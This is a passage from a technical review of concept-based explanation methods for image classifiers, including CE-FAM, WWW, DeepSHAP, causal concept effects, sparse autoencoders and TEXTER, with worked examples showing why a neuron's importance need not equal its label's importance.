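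The contribution is not a Shapley value, because it is computed by masking the channels in only one order. Suppose masking four channels one after another lowers a probability of 0.90 to 0.80, 0.50, 0.45 and finally 0.40. The average fall from 0.90 is 0.36. In the opposite order, the probabilities might be 0.85, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.40, and the average fall would be 0.21, although the channels and the final probability are the same. Two concepts that share channels can also both get credit for the same fall, so the contributions need not add up to the total.

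Another weakness is that Kuroki and Yamasaki replace a masked channel with the average of all channels in its layer on the same image, rather than with the channel's own average over many images. Channels can have very different typical values, so the layer's average may be unusually high for one channel and unusually low for another. A channel whose value equals the layer's average appears to contribute nothing, whatever its weight.

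Unlike WWW's scores, these contributions can be negative. In one of Kuroki and Yamasaki's examples, ResNet-50 classified a photograph of an indigo bunting, a blue bird, as a goldfinch, and the concept "yellow" made a large negative contribution to "indigo bunting". When they masked the yellow regions of the photograph, the network classified it correctly. This test supports the explanation because it changes the image instead of the activations that produced the score. If the contributions were absolute values, "yellow" would still have ranked high, but a reader could not have told that it counted against the correct class.

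CE-FAM also works in any layer, whereas Kuroki and Yamasaki found that WWW's contributions were limited to concepts in the last block. On a photograph of a tench, WWW listed several neurons labelled "fish" with similar regions, while CE-FAM gave "fish" a single contribution. A single number is easier to read, but isn't necessarily more accurate. Kuroki and Yamasaki had no ground-truth contributions to compare with, so they evaluated this part of the method only by examining examples.

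### DeepSHAP applied to concepts

Kazmierczak and colleagues avoid assigning words to neurons by explaining their concept-based classifiers, whose second stage predicts the class from CLIP's concept scores. They apply DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of Shapley values for neural networks, to this second stage, with concept scores as the players rather than pixels or neurons. The explanation shows the five most important concepts, with a heatmap for each.

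DeepSHAP compares the actual inputs with reference inputs, so its results depend on which references the analyst chooses. If the second stage is a weighted sum and the reference is the average concept score, a concept's contribution is its weight times the difference between its score and that average. The contributions keep their signs and add up to the image's class score minus the class score at the reference.

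These properties hold for the scores the classifier receives, even if CLIP has detected the wrong thing. If CLIP gives "fin" a high score because of the lake, DeepSHAP can correctly measure how much that score mattered and still attribute the lake's effect to a fin. Kazmierczak and colleagues reduce this risk by using CHILI's object scores, but those scores were still only slightly better than chance at detecting whether a concept was visible. Kazmierczak and colleagues also give examples of the importance values, such as those for an orchard oriole, but don't test the values quantitatively. The method also can't replace WWW's scores for an existing ResNet-50, because that network has no layer of named concepts for DeepSHAP to use.

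## Why an important neuron need not mean an important concept

A neuron labelled "fish" can rank first for a prediction even if the fish in the picture didn't matter. This can happen when the label and the importance score are both correct. The label means that pictures of fish tend to activate the neuron. The score measures how much the output would change if the neuron had a different value. Something other than the fish might have activated the neuron in this particular picture.

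### What the two measurements leave out

The conclusion that the fish mattered depends on several claims, and each needs its own evidence:

| Claim | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| Pictures of fish activate the neuron | Generated images, or correlation over a probing set |
| The neuron changed the class score | Its Shapley value, or removing it |
| The fish activated the neuron in this photograph | The activation map, but only roughly |
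| The fish did not have an opposite effect through other neurons | None of the above |

In the penultimate layer, we can write down exactly what is missing. Let $x$ be the angler's photograph and $x'$ the same photograph with the fish edited out. The effect of the fish on the score of class $c$ is

$$y_c(x)-y_c(x')=\sum_k W_{ck}\,\bigl[a_k(x)-a_k(x')\bigr].$$

A neuron's importance score, $W_{ck}a_k(x)$, instead compares its activation with zero. Suppose that the "fin" neuron also responds to the angler's fingers, so its activation falls from 1.5 to only 0.6 when the fish disappears. The other neurons change slightly because more of the water and the hand is now visible:

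| Neuron's label | Activation with fish | Activation without fish | Weight | Neuron's contribution | Fish's effect through the neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fin | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | +1.20 | +0.72 |
| water | 2.0 | 2.2 | 0.1 | +0.20 | −0.02 |
| hand | 1.8 | 2.0 | −0.5 | −0.90 | +0.10 |
| Sum | | | | +0.50 | +0.80 |

The "fin" neuron contributes 1.2, but the fish raises the score by only 0.8. If the fingers alone had activated the neuron, its contribution would still be 1.2, and the fish would have had no effect through that neuron. Ranking neurons can also understate a concept's importance, because a concept that slightly activates hundreds of neurons can matter a lot without any of them ranking high.

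Even with better tests of labels, an important neuron need not mean an important concept. Oikarinen and colleagues limit their human evaluation to the step from image to activation, and say that rigorously testing the step from activation to output will need a different method.

### Changing the concept in the image

The direct way to find out whether a concept matters is to change it and see what the classifier does. *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (2019) defines the effect of a concept $C$ on a classifier's output $f$ as

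$$\mathrm{CaCE}(C)=\mathbb E[f(I)\mid do(C=1)]-\mathbb E[f(I)\mid do(C=0)],$$

where $I$ is an image. The notation $do(C=1)$ means that someone puts the concept into the image, rather than selecting images that already contain it. Photographs with lakes contain more fish than photographs without lakes, so comparing the two groups would make "lake" seem important even to a classifier that uses only the fish. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) makes the same distinction between this measure and TCAV, whose scores capture only an association between concept and prediction.

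An analyst can measure how much of the effect passes through one neuron by giving the network the edited photograph while holding that neuron at its original value. In the example, removing the fish lowers the score by 0.80. With the "fin" neuron held at 1.5, the score falls by only 0.08, so 90% of the fish's effect passes through that neuron. The experiments described earlier measured the two steps separately. Editing a volcano out of a photograph showed what activated a neuron, and removing the "snow" unit showed how that unit affected the output.

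The hard part is changing one concept and nothing else. The 2022 work describes doing this either in settings where the concept can be controlled or by using a generative model to produce images with and without it. *OCCAM* (2026) removes individual concepts from real images, records how the classifier's scores change, and then combines the results from many images. This requires no access to the network's neurons.

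*Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2026) points out that masking part of an image can't show whether "snake body" or "scaly texture" mattered, because the masks for both would cover nearly the same pixels. Some concepts, such as the relation between two objects, have no region of their own to mask.

Removal tests also can't reveal the importance of a feature that is already absent. A channel may help the network recognise a Border Collie partly because the photograph shows no features of a Leonberger. Hesse and colleagues look for such cases by computing pixel importance for one class on images of other classes. If Leonberger features count against "Border Collie", they receive negative values for that class on photographs of Leonbergers, which a photograph of a Border Collie alone could not show. These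 values can be noisy and aren't proof by themselves, so Hesse and colleagues combine them with tests that insert patches into images.

### Several neurons with one label, and several concepts in one neuron

Labels and neurons do not match one to one. For the tench, WWW gave several neurons the label "fish". Whether adding up their scores gives the importance of "fish" depends on how the neurons interact.

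Suppose two neurons are labelled "fish", one is labelled "water", and the output is 1 only if all three are present. Whichever neuron joins last contributes 1 and the others contribute 0. Each neuron is last in two of the six possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3, and the two "fish" neurons have 2/3 in total. If we treat the two "fish" neurons as a single player, there are only two players, each last in half the orders, so "fish" gets 1/2.

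Adding can also give too little. The second game below is the earlier case of a duplicated neuron, with an output of 1 if "water" and at least one "fish" neuron are present:

| | All three needed | "Water" and either "fish" neuron needed |
|---|---|---|
| Each "fish" neuron | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| "Water" neuron | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Sum for "fish" | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| "Fish" as one player | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The sum therefore depends on how many neurons share the label, which has nothing to do with how much the fish in the picture mattered. If nine "fish" neurons and one "water" neuron were all needed, the "fish" values would add up to 0.9, while the value of "fish" as a single player would still be 0.5.

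In the penultimate layer, an analyst can add neurons' signed contributions to a class score, because each neuron contributes the same amount whatever the others do. WWW's absolute values can't be added even in that layer, because contributions with opposite signs no longer cancel. Treating neurons that share a concept as one player in the Shapley calculation avoids these errors, but the analyst must first decide whether "fish", "fin" and "tench" are the same concept.

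Polysemantic neurons cause the opposite problem, because one label receives credit that belongs to several concepts. CLIP-Dissect labels one ResNet-50 neuron "lobster", but the neuron also responds to wind instruments. If it contributes to the prediction "oboe", an explanation would list "lobster" as a reason. Another neuron, labelled "aquarium", also responds to digital clocks, perhaps because both often glow in the dark. A common explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which is that networks represent concepts as combinations of neurons, so one neuron can help represent several concepts.

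### How often a labelled neuron finds its concept

Kuroki and Yamasaki tested whether neurons with a given label respond at the right place in an image. They used the Broden images, which have human-drawn masks, and took the four best candidates for each concept. The candidates were activation maps of single neurons for CLIP-Dissect and WWW, and combined maps from four layers for their own method, CE-FAM.

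Kuroki and Yamasaki devised the metric themselves. It keeps the top $n$% of a map's values, measures their overlap with the mask, and repeats this for different values of $n$. The area under the resulting curve depends on the size of the object, so they rescale it to

$$\mathrm{NRA}=\frac{\mathrm{AUC}-\mathrm{AUC}_{\mathrm{low}}}{\mathrm{AUC}_{\mathrm{high}}-\mathrm{AUC}_{\mathrm{low}}},$$

where the low value comes from a random region and the high value from a perfect one. If these are 0.06 and 0.22, a map with an area of 0.15 has a normalized region accuracy (NRA) of 0.09/0.16, or 0.56. A score above 0.5 counts as a hit. The hit rates on ResNet-50 were:

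| | CLIP-Dissect | WWW | CE-FAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 0.215 | 0.154 | 0.436 |
| Parts | 0.113 | 0.052 | 0.185 |
| Colours | 0.270 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| Materials | 0.198 | 0.063 | 0.255 |
| Average | 0.199 | 0.114 | 0.247 |
| Average, top candidate only | 0.105 | 0.048 | 0.149 |

All rows but the last give flattering results, because Kuroki and Yamasaki used the human mask to pick the best of the four candidates, and an analyst explaining a new photograph has no such mask. With only the top candidate, WWW found the region about one time in 20.

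Some of these misses are for concepts that WWW or CLIP-Dissect had not assigned to any neuron. When such concepts are left out, the average NRA is 0.334 for CLIP-Dissect, 0.278 for WWW and 0.361 for CE-FAM, so the methods are closer than they appear from the hit rates. Single neurons also did much better on whole objects that are ImageNet classes. On masks for those classes, the hit rates were 0.662 for CLIP-Dissect, 0.674 for WWW and 0.744 for CE-FAM.

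The test starts with a concept and looks for a neuron, while an explanation starts with an important neuron and prints its label, so the hit rates don't measure the share of explanations that are correct. They are still good evidence that, for most concepts other than class names, one labelled neuron rarely shows where the concept is.

### Combining activation maps

CE-FAM represents each concept by many channels at once. Its small network, which predicts CLIP's image vector, takes 3,840 numbers per image, the averages of the activation maps from four stages of ResNet-50. The inner product of this predicted vector with the vector of a text $t$ is the concept score $S^t$. The concept's region in layer $l$ is then

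$$R_t^l=\mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_k \beta_k^t A_k^l\Bigr),$$

where $\beta_k^t$ is the average gradient of $S^t$ with respect to the channel's activation map $A_k^l$.

A weighted sum of channels can cancel an unwanted response in a single channel. Suppose one channel has the value 1 on the fish and 0.5 on the angler's hand, while another has 0 on the fish and 1 on the hand. With weights of 1 and −0.5, the sum is 1 on the fish and 0 on the hand.

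This works less well for colours. Kuroki and Yamasaki suggest that a few channels are enough to represent a colour and that adding more introduces noise. The quality of the vision-language model also matters, since replacing CLIP with SigLIP raised the average hit rate from 0.247 to 0.295.

CE-FAM gives each concept one region and one contribution, so there are no separate "fish" scores to add up. However, its small network learns to imitate CLIP, not the classifier, so it may find a fish using channels that the classifier hardly uses. CE-FAM's contribution score addresses this by masking those channels and measuring the class probability, but the channels may also carry information about the hand or the lake.

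### Describing a neuron as a weighted sum

Linear Explanations keeps the single neuron but gives it several concepts with weights. It predicts the activation on image $x$ as

$$s(x)=\sum_i w_i\,P(c_i\mid x),$$

where $P(c_i\mid x)$ is the probability that concept $c_i$ is present, according to dataset labels or SigLIP. To keep the list short, Oikarinen and Weng add one concept at a time and stop when the correlation with the real activations rises by less than 0.02, or after ten concepts.

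Such a sum could in principle divide a neuron's importance between concepts. Suppose the explanation of the "fin" neuron is 1.0 × fish + 0.4 × hand, and both are certainly present in the angler's photograph. The predicted activation is then 1.4, and the actual activation is 1.5. Multiplying by the neuron's weight of 0.8 splits its contribution of 1.2 into 0.80 for the fish, 0.32 for the hand and 0.08 left unexplained.

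For real neurons, the unexplained part is much larger. Linear Explanations reached a correlation of 0.38 on ResNet-50, so its predictions account for only about 14% of the variation in activation. Using more concepts does not guarantee a better explanation. In a comparison by Oikarinen and colleagues, a method that combines 15 concepts with logical operators had a correlation of 0.15.

Oikarinen and Weng also ran a test that comes close to the missing step between concept and output. They replaced a neuron's activations with the values predicted from its label and measured how much the network's loss changed on each image. The ablation score is

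$$\alpha=1-\frac{\sum_x |L_{\text{predicted}}(x)-L(x)|}{\sum_x |L_{\text{mean}}(x)-L(x)|},$$

where $L$ is the original loss and $L_{\text{mean}}$ is the loss when the neuron always has its average value. A perfect prediction scores 1. If the labelled concept explained most of what a neuron does for the network, the score should be high. The averages for the last block of ResNet-50 were 0.014 for MILAN, 0.017 for Network Dissection, 0.022 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.073 for Linear Explanations. Replacing a neuron with the prediction from its CLIP-Dissect label therefore disturbed the loss only about 2% less than replacing it with a constant.

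This is the strongest evidence here against treating a neuron's importance as its label's importance. Some of the shortfall may come from SigLIP, which estimated whether each concept was present. Oikarinen and Weng believe much of it arises because many neurons have no simple explanation. The test also averages over all images, so a label could do better on the images where its neuron matters most.

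### Replacing neurons with sparse units

If neurons mix concepts, another option is to label the units of a sparse autoencoder instead. It computes the unit values $\phi(v)$ from a layer's activation vector $v$ and then reconstructs the vector from them:

$$\phi(v)=\sigma\bigl(W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{\top}(v-b)\bigr),\qquad \hat v=W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\top}\phi(v)+b.$$

Here $\sigma$ is a function that sets most units to zero. In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025) trained such autoencoders on CLIP and similar image encoders, usually allowing about 20 active units per image.

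They judge each unit by its MonoSemanticity score, which measures how similar the images that activate it are to each other. For unit $k$, they rescale the activations to run from 0 to 1, written $\tilde a_n$ for image $n$, and compute

$$\mathrm{MS}_k=\frac{\sum_{n<m}\tilde a_n\tilde a_m\,s_{nm}}{\sum_{n<m}\tilde a_n\tilde a_m},$$

where $s_{nm}$ is the cosine similarity of two images according to DINOv2, a separate image encoder. Suppose two pictures of koalas have a similarity of 0.9 and each has a similarity of 0.1 to a picture of a ruler. A unit with activations of 1, 1 and 0.2 on the three pictures scores 0.94/1.4, or 0.67. If the ruler activates it just as strongly, the score falls to 0.37.

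In a study with 1,000 questions, people judged which of two units was more focused on a single concept, and their answers matched the score 82.8% of the time. Agreement was 56.6% when the two scores differed by less than 0.1 and 100% when they differed by more than 0.8.

The best original neuron in each CLIP layer scored 0.01. The best autoencoder unit scored between 0.57 and 0.86 when the autoencoder had as many units as the layer had neurons, and 1.00 when it had 64 times as many. With equal numbers of units and neurons, about 90% of the autoencoder units for CLIP's last layer scored higher than the original neurons.

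Part of this large difference may come from how the score treats typical activations. For example, a unit might activate fully on the ten parrot images in a set of 1,000, where the parrot images have a similarity of 0.8 to each other and all other pairs have a similarity of 0. If the unit is at zero on the other 990 images, it scores 0.8. If it is at 0.5 on them, it scores less than 0.001, even though its top images are the same. Sparse units are at zero on most images by design, whereas ordinary neurons that take both positive and negative values end up near the middle of the scale.

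The original neurons were also an easy baseline to beat. They came from the residual stream, the running sum that passes from layer to layer in a transformer, where single neurons have no special role. Oikarinen and Weng found that, in the last block of another vision transformer, CLIP-Dissect's labels had an average correlation of 0.03 with residual-stream neurons and 0.17 with neurons inside the block. A sparse autoencoder might therefore improve less on the channels of a ResNet-50.

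Sparse units can make the link to the output easier to test. When Pach and colleagues fixed the value of one unit in CLIP's image encoder, they could insert its concept into the answers of LLaVA, a language model that receives images through CLIP, or suppress it. But the MonoSemanticity score involves neither words nor predictions. A unit that responds to only two nearly identical photographs would score close to 1, however little it affected the output. A very wide autoencoder may also divide one concept between many units, which brings back the problem of adding up their importance. Any effect that depends on the reconstruction error can't be attributed to a unit.

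### Describing only the features that mattered

*Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2026) presents TEXTER, which describes the important neurons together instead of labelling each one. TEXTER uses integrated gradients to find the six neurons that contributed most to a prediction, then generates a "concept image" that activates all six as strongly as possible. A learned linear map converts the classifier's features for this image into CLIP's space. TEXTER then retrieves the closest phrases from a list of 130 that two language models wrote for the photograph and its predicted class. For a photograph of a cat among cushions, an older method that compares the whole image with the phrases returned "cushions", while TEXTER returned "whisker spots".

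ResNet-50 assigned 92% of the concept images to the class it had predicted for the original photograph. For a vision transformer the figure was 11%, but it rose to 99% when the units came from a sparse autoencoder. The concept images therefore contain enough evidence for the predicted class. The phrases are harder to judge because the main evaluation measured their similarity to TEXTER's own concept images. On ResNet-50, the average CLIP similarity was 0.227 for TEXTER, 0.207 for the older method and 0.205 for random phrases from the list.

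TEXTER also does not establish what in the photograph activated the neurons. If the angler's fingers activated the "fin" neuron, the generated image may still show fins, because fins activate that neuron most. The phrase would then describe the neuron's strongest stimulus, as an ordinary label does.

The same three researchers later tested whether TEXTER's phrases support the prediction. Their newer method, FaithTrace, finds the direction in the classifier's feature space that most increases the similarity to a phrase. It then measures whether a small step in that direction raises or lowers the class score. The table gives the share of top-ranked phrases that lowered it:

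| | ResNet-50 | DINO ViT-S/8, a vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Random phrase | 85.5% | 78.7% |
| Older method | 39.0% | 48.7% |
| TEXTER | 25.4% | 62.5% |
| FaithTrace | 3.6% | 4.2% |

FaithTrace chooses its phrases by this same measure, so its low figures are expected. The high figures for random phrases are more surprising, because those phrases come from a list that the language models wrote to describe the predicted class. CLIP tends to place texts and images in separate regions of its space, so moving towards any text may also mean moving away from the class. Some of TEXTER's failures could therefore come from the measure.

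The directions also depend on CLIP's associations. FaithTrace returned "glass aquarium" for a photograph of a goldfish, and Yamauchi and colleagues conclude that the aquarium drove the prediction. But goldfish and aquariums often appear together, so the direction for "glass aquarium" may include features of the fish. Editing out the aquarium and keeping the goldfish would test their conclusion.
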